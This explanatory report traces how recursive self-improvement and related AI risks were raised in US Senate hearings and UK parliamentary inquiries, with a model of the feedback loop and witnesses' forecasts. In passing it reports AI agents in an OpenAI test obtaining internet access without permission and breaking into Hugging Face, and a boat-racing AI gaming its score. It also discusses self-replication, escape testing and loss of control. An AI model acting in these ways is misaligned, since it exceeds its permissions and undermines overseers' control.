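# Recursive self-improvement in US and UK legislative hearings and committee reports

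## What is recursive self-improvement, and how does a claim about it reach a legislature?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better or faster. Since 2023, executives, researchers and former employees of AI companies have described it to committees of the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Legislators did little in response at first. In 2024 a House of Representatives task force published a report on AI that did not address the subject, and a House of Lords committee doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe in the near term. By 2026 committees in both countries were explicitly discussing recursive self-improvement.

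The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, set out the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the term "recursive self-improvement" from a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term. Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human intellectually, but present-day versions start earlier, with automated AI research, in which AI systems do the coding, experiments and planning that go into new AI systems.

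People use the term in a wide and a narrow sense. Ord uses the wide sense, which covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, systems that modify themselves and systems that build a separate successor, and gains that grow explosively and gains that soon taper off. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, uses the narrow sense, in which a model builds better versions of itself "without human guidance". According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some AI companies count any AI contribution to model improvement, while others count only full autonomy. In that article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because developers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony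 Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, uses the term for a system that designs its successor, which then designs the next one.

Two witnesses could therefore agree on every fact about today's laboratories and still give opposite answers when a committee member asks whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development, a question that anyone drafting a bill on the subject also has to answer. The wide sense is safer for reading testimony because it does not assume that people are no longer involved or that progress will explode.

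### Four claims that hearings mix with it

AI can improve quickly even if AI does none of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) traces progress to more computing power, which companies get by spending more or buying better chips, and to better software, meaning algorithms, training methods and data. Human researchers can drive both. A witness who presents a chart of rising test scores therefore shows that progress is fast, but not whether it comes from a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI. Such a loop can also exist and add only a little speed.

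Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people at most intellectual work, though witnesses define it in different ways. Recursive self-improvement requires much less, since a system could be very good at training AI models and poor at much else. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it happens on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. AGI could also arrive without an intelligence explosion if new ideas became hard enough to find. Superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is a possible result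 of recursive self-improvement but isn't part of its definition.

Self-replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers. A copy is no better than the original, so replication alone improves nothing. It is easily confused with self-improvement because the argument for an explosion also involves copies, in very large numbers. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and from a research benchmark on which models used about 500,000 tokens for a task that takes a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the labour of 20 million researchers. A tenfold margin either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. In this calculation, the company starts the copies on its own machines and for its own purposes. A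 system that spreads to other people's computers raises a security problem, but its ability to spread doesn't show that it can design a better model.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Scribner notes that crossing the self-improvement threshold is not dangerous in itself; the fear is about what happens if people lack control at that point. Chan and colleagues describe how self-improvement could lead to loss of control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the expertise to fix them, and a system with goals its developers did not intend could corrupt the training of its successors. Control can also fail without self-improvement. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. In trying to complete the tests, agents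 coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The feedback loop in numbers

Better AI systems do more research, but research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Whether the loop speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Forethought uses a simple model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In this model, r is the number of times AI quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles, where "quality" means the amount of research the systems can do on those chips.

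The timing follows in two steps. To double quality once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. Meanwhile the AI workforce has become twice as productive, which halves the time that any given amount of research takes. Each doubling therefore lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months:

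| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Research gets harder in all three rows, but the rows differ in whether it gets harder faster than the workforce grows. After seven years, quality has risen eightfold with r at 0.5 and 128-fold with r at 1. With r at 2, the time between doublings shrinks so fast that the equation gives infinite quality after about 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this; modellers assume that some limit intervenes first. Growth can also be large when r is below 1. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and AI capacity grows about thirtyfold in just under a year before progress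 slows.

So it matters a great deal whether r is above or below 1, and nobody has measured it well. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1. Using the averages, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. (The formula above doesn't give this figure directly because their equation has an extra term for how much additional researchers contribute.) With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would then increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

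These estimates use data from years when computing power was growing fast, so they may credit researchers with gains that came from better chips, and the true r on fixed hardware may be lower. They also measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers. Most ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which biases them downward. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), the source of the estimates, attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Researchers cannot yet determine r precisely, so the evidence does not support a witness who tells a committee that progress will certainly accelerate or certainly will not.

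The model also leaves things out, including computing power. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a million automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips may spend much of their time waiting. Chan and colleagues say the limited data weigh against a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they must. Forethought gives a partial answer by noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.

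Experiments and training also take time, however large the workforce. Large training runs can last three months or more. Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the "generation time", and shows that if it cannot fall below some minimum, progress comes in steps. Progress may still outpace any exponential curve if each step is sufficiently larger than the one before, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time, as it does in the continuous equation.

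The model also leaves out people. It begins once AI does all the research, whereas the speed-ups that companies now report come from laboratories where humans still set direction and check results. If a company requires its staff to approve each new system before it joins the research, every round takes longer, and a legislature could require that approval by law. Forethought imagines societies tightening rules when progress feels too fast and relaxing them when it feels slow, as governments did with Covid lockdowns. This might keep growth close to the middle row of the table. Of the model's omissions, this one concerns legislators most directly, because it is partly up to them and the others are matters of engineering.

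### What a hearing or an inquiry can establish

In the United States, such claims mostly enter the record at committee hearings. *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (2006), from Congress's own research office, the Congressional Research Service, describes them as the main formal way for committees to collect information. Some hearings examine a bill. Others review and supervise the work of the executive branch, according to the Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026).

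The committee invites its witnesses. According to another edition of *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, witnesses submit written testimony in advance and usually summarise it aloud, and each member then has five minutes to question each witness. In the Senate, the parties commonly take turns asking questions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* notes that staff often draft them. Members can also send written "questions for the record" afterwards. Committees generally print the transcript, though they are not required to. The written testimony and later answers often deserve more attention than the spoken exchanges, because five minutes is too short to ask what a witness means by self-improvement and then what evidence supports the forecast.

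A transcript is good evidence of who made a claim, when they made it, and what members asked about it, but it does not establish that the claim is true. A witness's statement is not a finding of the committee, which may not make any findings. The balance of opinion on a panel also does not measure opinion in the field, because the committee chose the panel.

Company executives who testify on this subject also have an unusual advantage over their questioners, because they can cite internal figures that no member is able to check. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that the useful information comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. Independent experts have to work from whatever the companies released.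 The companies also have money at stake; Salvaggio sets Anthropic's figures on AI-written code beside its plan to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This doesn't show that the executives are wrong, but it does make it more useful to ask for data than for opinions. To estimate r properly, for instance, Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for automated researchers.

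A congressional task force is a temporary group of members whom a chamber's leaders appoint to study a subject. Its report carries more collective weight than testimony because the members put their names to its findings and recommendations, but it does not change the law or commit either chamber to a vote. If the report does not mention an idea, readers cannot tell from the report alone whether members rejected it, failed to agree on it or never discussed it.

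The UK's nearest equivalent to both is the select committee inquiry. UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains that each government department has a House of Commons committee of up to 11 members to examine its spending, policies and administration, while Lords committees cover broader or more specialist subjects. A committee gathers written evidence, questions witnesses in person and can hire specialist advisers. An inquiry usually ends in a report, though UK Parliament's *Inquiry* does not say that it always does. To produce a report, members must weigh conflicting evidence and state their conclusions, which nobody has to do in a US hearing. Those conclusions depend on the quality of the evidence the committee received, and they can date quickly on a fast-moving subject.

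The report does not bind the government. Ministers normally reply, and they have undertaken to do so within two months where possible, but this is a convention. In June 2026 an MP complained in the Commons that the health department had ignored testimony on cosmetic procedures. According to *Point of Order* in Hansard, the official record, the Chair replied that departments should explain any delay to the committee but that the Chair had "no power to compel" a response. A reply shows which recommendations ministers accept and their stated reasons for refusing the rest. It gives the government's position and is not an independent check on the committee's work. A committee that finds the reply inadequate can publish it with its own comments or take further evidence.

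## What did AI company leaders and researchers tell Congress in 2023?

In 2023 witnesses told the US Senate that AI was advancing very fast, that systems as capable as people might arrive in a few years or in half a century, and that a dangerous system might copy itself to other computers. They said very little about AI improving AI. Most of this record comes from two hearings of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, on 16 May and 25 July, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as the senior Republican. A prominent sceptic testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September, and a closed forum in December included a much darker forecast.

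### 16 May: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

ChatGPT had been public for less than six months when the subcommittee first met. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had spoken in an imitation of his voice. In much of the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), senators try to work out what kind of technology they are dealing with. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, asked whether AI differed from earlier inventions in degree or in kind, and remarked that the founders had meant the Senate to slow things down.

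Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said government would have to step in as models grew more powerful. His opening statement gave no date for human-level AI. He asked senators to think of GPT-4, then his company's latest model, as a tool, not a creature, and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs.

Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, since job losses were Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI methods, then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry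 would do significant harm to the world, and that this could happen in many ways. He did not describe any of them, or explain how a machine might come to threaten humanity, through self-improvement or otherwise.

Marcus thought AGI was a long way off. He suggested it might take 50 years, and predicted that in 20 years people would laugh at how unreliable the systems of 2023 had been and how badly they planned and reasoned. In the short term, he worried about what developers were building on top of them. A month after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, and other developers soon produced Auto-GPT, a program with direct internet access and the ability to write source code. A system that writes code might one day help to write better AI, but in his statement, Marcus treated Auto-GPT as a security problem and a tool useful to criminals.

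Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, took the calmest view of the three. She said that AI was "just a tool" and that Congress should regulate what people do with it.

Later in the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman proposed an agency that would license work above a certain level of capability and set tests for a model to pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside machines. Marcus, replying to the view that the genie was already out of the bottle, said that some genies were still inside. He gave self-improving machines as an example of something nobody had yet built and perhaps nobody should.

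### 25 July: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

The July panel was more alarmed. Blumenthal said that "the science fiction image" of an autonomous, self-replicating device out of control riveted his constituents, and that the witnesses' testimony had in a way reinforced that nightmare. According to the transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he added that the pace of development had accelerated. He attributed this to the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms, but did not describe a feedback loop.

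Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI already posed risks of bias and misinformation, that its misuse in science and engineering would come next, and that in the long term models might threaten humanity as they became truly autonomous. He spent his opening statement on misuse, particularly in biology. He said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI tools could supply, incompletely and unreliably, some of the knowledge for making biological weapons that textbooks and search engines don't contain. Extrapolating, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

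Amodei was vaguer about autonomy. He told Blumenthal that risks from truly autonomous models were further off than the biological ones, but perhaps not by much. He raised the timing again when Hawley asked about America's dependence on chips from Taiwan, saying that new factories in the United States would take five to seven years and that dangerous AI could arrive before then. Asked about Auto-GPT, he said such systems were not yet very effective at acting on the internet but showed where the field was heading.

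Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, said that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level intelligence was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or a few decades. He said the short end of that range, about five years, was really worrisome because it would leave too little time to prepare.

In his second round of questions, Blumenthal said that all three witnesses seemed to agree superhuman AI was not decades away and perhaps just a couple of years away. Bengio corrected him, saying it might take a few years or as long as two decades, since nobody can predict research. Amodei's estimate of two to three years had been about biological weapons. Blumenthal had conflated a forecast about misuse with a much less certain one about superhuman AI, and the difference matters to anyone citing the hearing for its timelines.

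Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who also gave evidence to the House of Lords, said the most about how AGI might come about. In *Written Testimony*, he reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than they used to think. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would not be surprised to see something like AGI within a decade, and gave Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 5 to 20 years, down from 30 to 50 or more. He also cited the investor Ian Hogarth, who had counted $20 billion of investment in eight AGI companies in three months, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation over the same period.

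Russell's own view was more cautious than these quotations suggest. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce AGI. He said language models had no lasting memory, could not deliberate at length before answering, and still got long additions wrong despite all the worked examples in their training data. He listed three missing pieces: a consistent internal model of the world, a way of learning that builds on earlier discoveries, and the ability to plan over long periods. He declined to predict when researchers would find them.

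Russell used a story from physics to argue that this uncertainty should not comfort anyone. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about a breakthrough, but it does not show that one is near, and Russell used it only to argue for preparing early. Blumenthal retold it at the start of his questions and then asked the panel about threats to the 2024 election.

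Russell also quoted a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, who thought that once machine thinking had started it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that machines should eventually be expected to take control. Russell's testimony gave the senators no reason why this would happen quickly. Turing had suggested one, which was that the machines would talk to one another to sharpen their wits. Russell's quotation leaves out that sentence, although it is the part of the prediction that most resembles self-improvement.

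The hearing's best example of AI helping to build AI came up in a discussion of wages. Hawley had read that workers in Kenya were paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT, and he asked how common such practices were. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed less of this labour because it used constitutional AI, in which one copy of a system helps to train another according to written principles. This was a small instance of recursive self-improvement under the wide definition, and it was already in commercial use. Hawley welcomed the answer as good news for workers and moved on to American jobs, and neither man mentioned what might follow if AI took over more of the work of training AI.

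Three years later, Kokotajlo made that the centre of his Senate testimony. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. In November 2026, ABC News reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

### How often the words appear

A word search gives a rough measure of what speakers had in mind at the 25 July hearing. The spoken record contains "self-replicat" twice, both times from Blumenthal, and does not contain "self-improv", "improve itself" or "recursive". Blumenthal used the word in his opening and again near the end, when he noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models for the risk of self-replication. Among the witnesses, Russell wanted a switch to shut down systems that "replicate themselves", and Amodei listed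 "autonomous replication" among the risks to test for. Russell's written testimony contains "self-replicat" twice and none of the other three search terms.

In the May hearing, none of the four strings occurs in the opening statements or the first three senators' rounds of questions, but Altman's answer to Kennedy was about self-replication and Marcus's remark about genies was about self-improvement. In the Intelligence Committee's September hearing, none of the four occurs in the opening statements or any senator's main round of questions.

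Witnesses and senators in 2023 talked more about self-replication than self-improvement, but said little about either. They spent far more time on elections, deepfakes, jobs, privacy and biological weapons. A keyword search can miss an idea that a speaker words differently, as Amodei did with constitutional AI, but the full July exchanges contain no discussion of a feedback loop under another name.

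Replication may have got the attention it did because it is a distinct event. In a test, a model either copies itself to another machine or fails to, and two companies had already run such tests. Self-improvement comes in degrees, from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to a laboratory without people. It may also have helped that replication is easier to picture. Blumenthal compared it to a virus, and he could ask for a brake to stop it. But a rule against copying would not stop a company from using its models, on its own computers, to build better ones.

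### Yann LeCun's doubts, and the replies

The best-known sceptic to testify that year was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He appeared before the Intelligence Committee on 19 September at a hearing on national security. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a nearly word-for-word record of the session.

Senator John Cornyn asked why people had suddenly started to talk about a field that dates from 1956. LeCun replied that researchers had repeatedly found a new idea and believed it would lead to machines as intelligent as people. Each idea solved some problems but did not produce human-level intelligence. He thought the same was true of language models. They handled language at least as well as people do, but were "very far from having human intelligence" because nobody knew how to train a machine to learn as efficiently as a person or even an animal.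 He said this was why no one could buy a domestic robot that clears the table and fills the dishwasher.

He also argued that when a language model seems to plan, it is retrieving plans from its training data and adapting them. He said systems that really planned existed only for games such as Go, poker and Diplomacy. He expected progress on real-world planning over the next decade, probably from a different design he called "objective-driven AI", in which a system works out an answer that satisfies constraints and guardrails. He expected such systems to be smarter than language models and easier to control. He thought human-level AI might come in a decade or two, but warned that this estimate could be wrong.

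LeCun did not mention recursive self-improvement, but his argument bears on it. Running a research programme takes planning, so if language models cannot plan, they cannot automate AI research, and recursive self-improvement would require another invention. His argument does not cover what would happen after that invention. It is also less reliable now than in 2023. According to Kokotajlo, by September 2026 AI was writing almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which were starting to train it to do the whole research process. LeCun himself had warned senators against extrapolating from the limits of current systems.

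The other two witnesses did not dispute LeCun's view of human-level AI. Benjamin Jensen, a military scholar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, announced the panel's "first major disagreement" over whether language models were already useful for military planning. He thought they were, because so much of planners' work is retrieving knowledge and defining problems, but he did not challenge LeCun's claim about reasoning.

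Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued that a country gains more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it first, and that such technologies take decades to affect productivity. His argument could support sceptics who expect slow change, but it has less force against an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a single laboratory before the technology had spread. Ding also challenged LeCun's confidence about safety. He described an AI system that OpenAI had trained to race a boat, which learned that it could score the most points by crashing. He said everyone involved had meant well, so the Senate should not rely on companies alone to make their systems safe. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, compared the boat to HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*.

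Russell had already given the better answer to LeCun in July, though the two agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Both thought language models were insufficient, and both named planning as a missing ability. But Russell wanted to regulate early, because the gap might close at any time and enormous sums were going into closing it. LeCun wanted basic AI models to stay open for anyone to study and adapt, and warned against regulating them "out of existence". A senator could choose between these policies without deciding who was right about when the gap would close, by judging whether regulating too early or too late would do more harm.

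### The statement to a closed forum

Warner and Senator Angus King both mentioned a meeting the week before, where 22 guests, mostly from technology companies and civil society, had talked to senators about AI. The meeting was part of the AI Insight Forum, a series that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, ran with senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young.

Schumer's forums left much weaker evidence than the Judiciary hearings. At the hearings, witnesses testified under oath and senators questioned them in public in timed rounds. The committee then printed the exchanges, and the May volume includes the witnesses' answers to written questions. The forums were held outside the committee system, behind closed doors and without an official transcript. Guests' written statements are public and show what they wanted to tell senators, but not whether any senator challenged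 it.

Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attended the forum of 6 December, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "recursive self-improvement", had helped to found the institute, a small nonprofit, in 2000. In *Written statement*, submitted to the forum and dated 29 November, Bourgon (2023) claimed that developers would probably soon build AI that surpassed people at most cognitive tasks, that they would lose control of it if they understood it no better than they did in 2023, and that the United States could act to reduce the danger.

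Forecasting was notoriously difficult, he wrote, but a growing number of researchers thought human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade and possibly within a few years. That put him towards the early end of what senators heard in 2023:

| Speaker | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 16 May | AGI in perhaps 50 years |
| Amodei | 25 July | Truly autonomous AI perhaps not much more than two to three years away |
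| Bengio | 25 July | Human-level AI in a few years or a few decades |
| Russell | 25 July | No date of his own; several breakthroughs still missing |
| LeCun | 19 September | Human-level AI in perhaps a decade or two |
| Bourgon | 29 November (written statement) | Human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade, possibly within a few years |

To explain what comes next, Bourgon argued that when researchers automate a task such as chess, machines soon overtake people at it for good, because people are nowhere near the limit of what is possible. He expected the same to happen with "advancing fields of science" and "building out new technologies". This argument does not rely on recursive self-improvement, which might be surprising given his institute's history. AI research is a field of science, so his argument covers the first step of recursive self-improvement, in which machines overtake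 people at AI research. He did not go on to the second, in which those machines build better ones.

The omission matters to his case because the chess argument gives a reason to expect superhuman systems eventually, but little indication of how quickly they would follow human-level ones. A feedback loop, if the evidence supported one, would be a reason to expect them to follow quickly. Bourgon needed such a reason because he thought alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match people's, might take several generations to solve. He concluded that if smarter-than-human AI came before a solution, the most likely outcome was human extinction. He also wrote that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat.

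### What the witnesses asked for

Most of the witnesses wanted new laws. Altman proposed licences and tests for developing and releasing models above "a threshold of capabilities". He had changed this position by the time he testified in 2025. Bengio wanted licences for people and organisations building powerful systems, with independent audits. He told Blumenthal that, by his own calculations, the right regulation and liability rules could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he did not set out those calculations in the hearing. Amodei asked for a set of safety tests before any new model reached the public, and did not mind which agency ran them as long as it happened fast. Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level body and a review by independent scientists before release, modelled on clinical trials.

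Russell went furthest in proposing red lines, which are behaviours that no system may show. He admitted that nobody knew how to write a rule that would ban exactly the systems that pose an existential risk, or even how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. He therefore proposed banning specific acts and removing any system that committed one from the market. His list included self-replication, breaking into other computers, helping to make biological weapons and defaming real people. Companies would also have to build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies, and use it if the system began to replicate. Russell expected the threat of a recall to push companies to understand their own products, because a company that could not prove the fault would never recur might go out of business.

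Bourgon made the most drastic requests. He wanted a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development, a register of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. He argued that voluntary company policies would not be enough because the financial incentive to continue development was too strong.

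Self-improvement was not an explicit trigger in any of these proposals, but some might have covered it, depending on the stage at which they applied. A laboratory can automate its research with a model it has not released. Montgomery's plan to regulate particular uses at the point "at which technology meets society" would probably miss such a model, as would Amodei's tests before public release and Russell's power of recall. Altman's licence would reach it because it covered development as well as release. So would Bourgon's, and so might a register of large training runs, which Russell raised as a possibility. But these measures depended on how capable a model was or how much computing power went into it, so a company could have handed most of its research to AI without having to tell anyone.

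The July witnesses supported one duty to disclose. Blumenthal said an AI company that discovered an alarming failure had no obligation to report it and nowhere to send a report. He asked whether the witnesses would favour a requirement like the one for aircraft accidents, and all three nodded. That duty would have covered failures, but companies could still have decided whether to disclose how much of their research their own models were doing.

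## What did former insiders tell the Senate in September 2024?

In 2023, much of what senators heard about the inside of AI companies came from their leaders. On 17 September 2024, the same Judiciary subcommittee questioned four people who had left technology companies or their boards. Two of them said that AGI might be only a few years away. None of the four described AI speeding up AI research, and no senator asked about it.

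Blumenthal and Hawley again led the hearing, titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". It was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

### What each witness had been able to see

Helen Toner was on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI from 2021 to November 2023. She left after the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. Throughout that time she also worked at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) draws on both jobs and on her contacts among AI researchers and executives. Directors mostly see what managers choose to report, and Hawley quoted her earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

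William Saunders had been much closer to the research. He spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, on the team looking for ways to understand and control advanced AI systems, before resigning in February 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) described long periods when security flaws would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass the access controls and steal GPT-4.

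David Evan Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, on teams working on election interference and responsible AI. Neither team existed by the time of the hearing. Margaret Mitchell was a researcher at Microsoft before she joined Google in 2016 and started its Ethical AI team. She worked at Hugging Face in 2024 but testified in a personal capacity. Both knew how large companies treat staff who raise awkward questions, but neither claimed inside knowledge of how close anyone was to AGI.

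### The dates, and the evidence for them

Toner thought the widest gap between AI companies and the public concerned AGI. People in Washington tended to treat it as science fiction or marketing, she said, while many scientists and engineers at the leading companies were seriously trying to build it. She and Saunders gave several estimates, which are easy to confuse:

| Whose estimate | What the witness said | Date implied |
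|---|---|---|
| Many people at AI companies, according to Toner | AGI achievable within 10 or 20 years | By 2034 or 2044 |
| Some people at AI companies, according to Toner | AGI in as little as one to three years | As early as September 2025 to September 2027 |
| Toner herself | Did not know how long | None |
| Saunders | AGI plausible in as little as three years | September 2027 at the earliest |
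| Saunders | A chance of 10% or more that AI capable of causing a catastrophe would exist in roughly three years | By about September 2027 |

Saunders added that it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years. He saw three years as an early possibility worth preparing for, and his 10% estimate was for a dangerous system, which need not be AGI. Blumenthal was less cautious in his opening remarks, describing one to three years as the latest prediction before the committee, although Toner had attributed that range only to some insiders.

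Saunders's main evidence of rapid progress was o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI had announced five days earlier. He said it had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing competition to winning a gold medal, and had done better than he had after years of training for the competition at school.

Saunders overstated what o1 could do in September 2024, because he left out that it reached a gold-medal score only when OpenAI relaxed the rules. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported that a version of o1 with extra training in programming had entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same rules as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each. It finished in the 49th percentile. Saunders was right about where the technology was going, since an OpenAI system did win gold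 a year later under the human limits on time and submissions. It beat all but five of 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

He also said that o1 was the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had published the same finding. It rated the risk as medium because such experts already know a great deal and the model could not help novices do the same, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*.

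Toner cited more than ten years of steady improvement, the billions of dollars going into the work, and the belief of many leading researchers that systems could get far more capable. She offered no test results, and she told senators that there was no agreed method for measuring progress towards AGI and that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect. That caveat applied to the short estimates she had passed on as much as to the long ones.

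### How close the hearing came to self-improvement

Saunders, whose job was AI research, said that o1 had outdone him in an area relevant to that job. He took the result as a sign that AGI was near, but did not ask what would happen when such a system could do the rest of his work. He then turned to jobs, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Toner came close to raising recursive self-improvement in a footnote, where she quoted an article by Bengio and other researchers. They saw no fundamental reason for AI to stop at human level, and noted that AI systems work faster than people and can run in millions of copies. Chan and colleagues later used that speed and those numbers to estimate how much research labour AI could supply, but Toner's quotation does not apply them to research. The transcript published by Hendrix contains none of the four search terms from the 2023 count.

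Hawley also asked her whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. She replied that it "depends entirely on how rapidly their research progresses." She said she would have serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and somewhat fewer if they were wrong. Hawley was short of time and moved on to China without asking why research might speed up.

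Nobody at the hearing mentioned self-improvement, but OpenAI was already testing for it. Before releasing o1, the company had judged the risk of "self-exfiltration, self-improvement, or resource acquisition" to be low under its Preparedness Framework, a set of voluntary rules for testing models, according to Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models*. Toner praised the idea behind the framework at the hearing, and Saunders cited it when he discussed weapons and hacking, so a senator could have asked what else it covered.

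The results would not have supported a claim that self-improvement had begun. Even in January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reported that the company's newer model did poorly on tests of the real-world machine learning research needed for self-improvement. But OpenAI took the possibility seriously enough to make it one of only three risk categories tracked under its revised framework, according to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. Senators heard the full argument two years later from Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee. The House task force, which published its report three months after this hearing, did not address the argument.

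### Mitchell's and Harris's priorities

Mitchell doubted that AGI was a useful goal. She told Blumenthal that she did not know what it meant for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She preferred to name the tasks a system should do and build models for those, because developers could then test and control the models more thoroughly. Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, called "general purpose" a myth, or a way of not being clear. She said that models learn whichever tasks their training data happens to contain, and that abilities such as translation do not appear by magic.

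Her main proposal was a science of training data. Companies rarely measure what is in the data they use, she said, so they cannot predict what a model will do. She compared this practice to baking without knowing what eggs do to a cake. She thought the research would help with present harms and existential risk, since a model is most likely to do something terrible if its data contains something similar.

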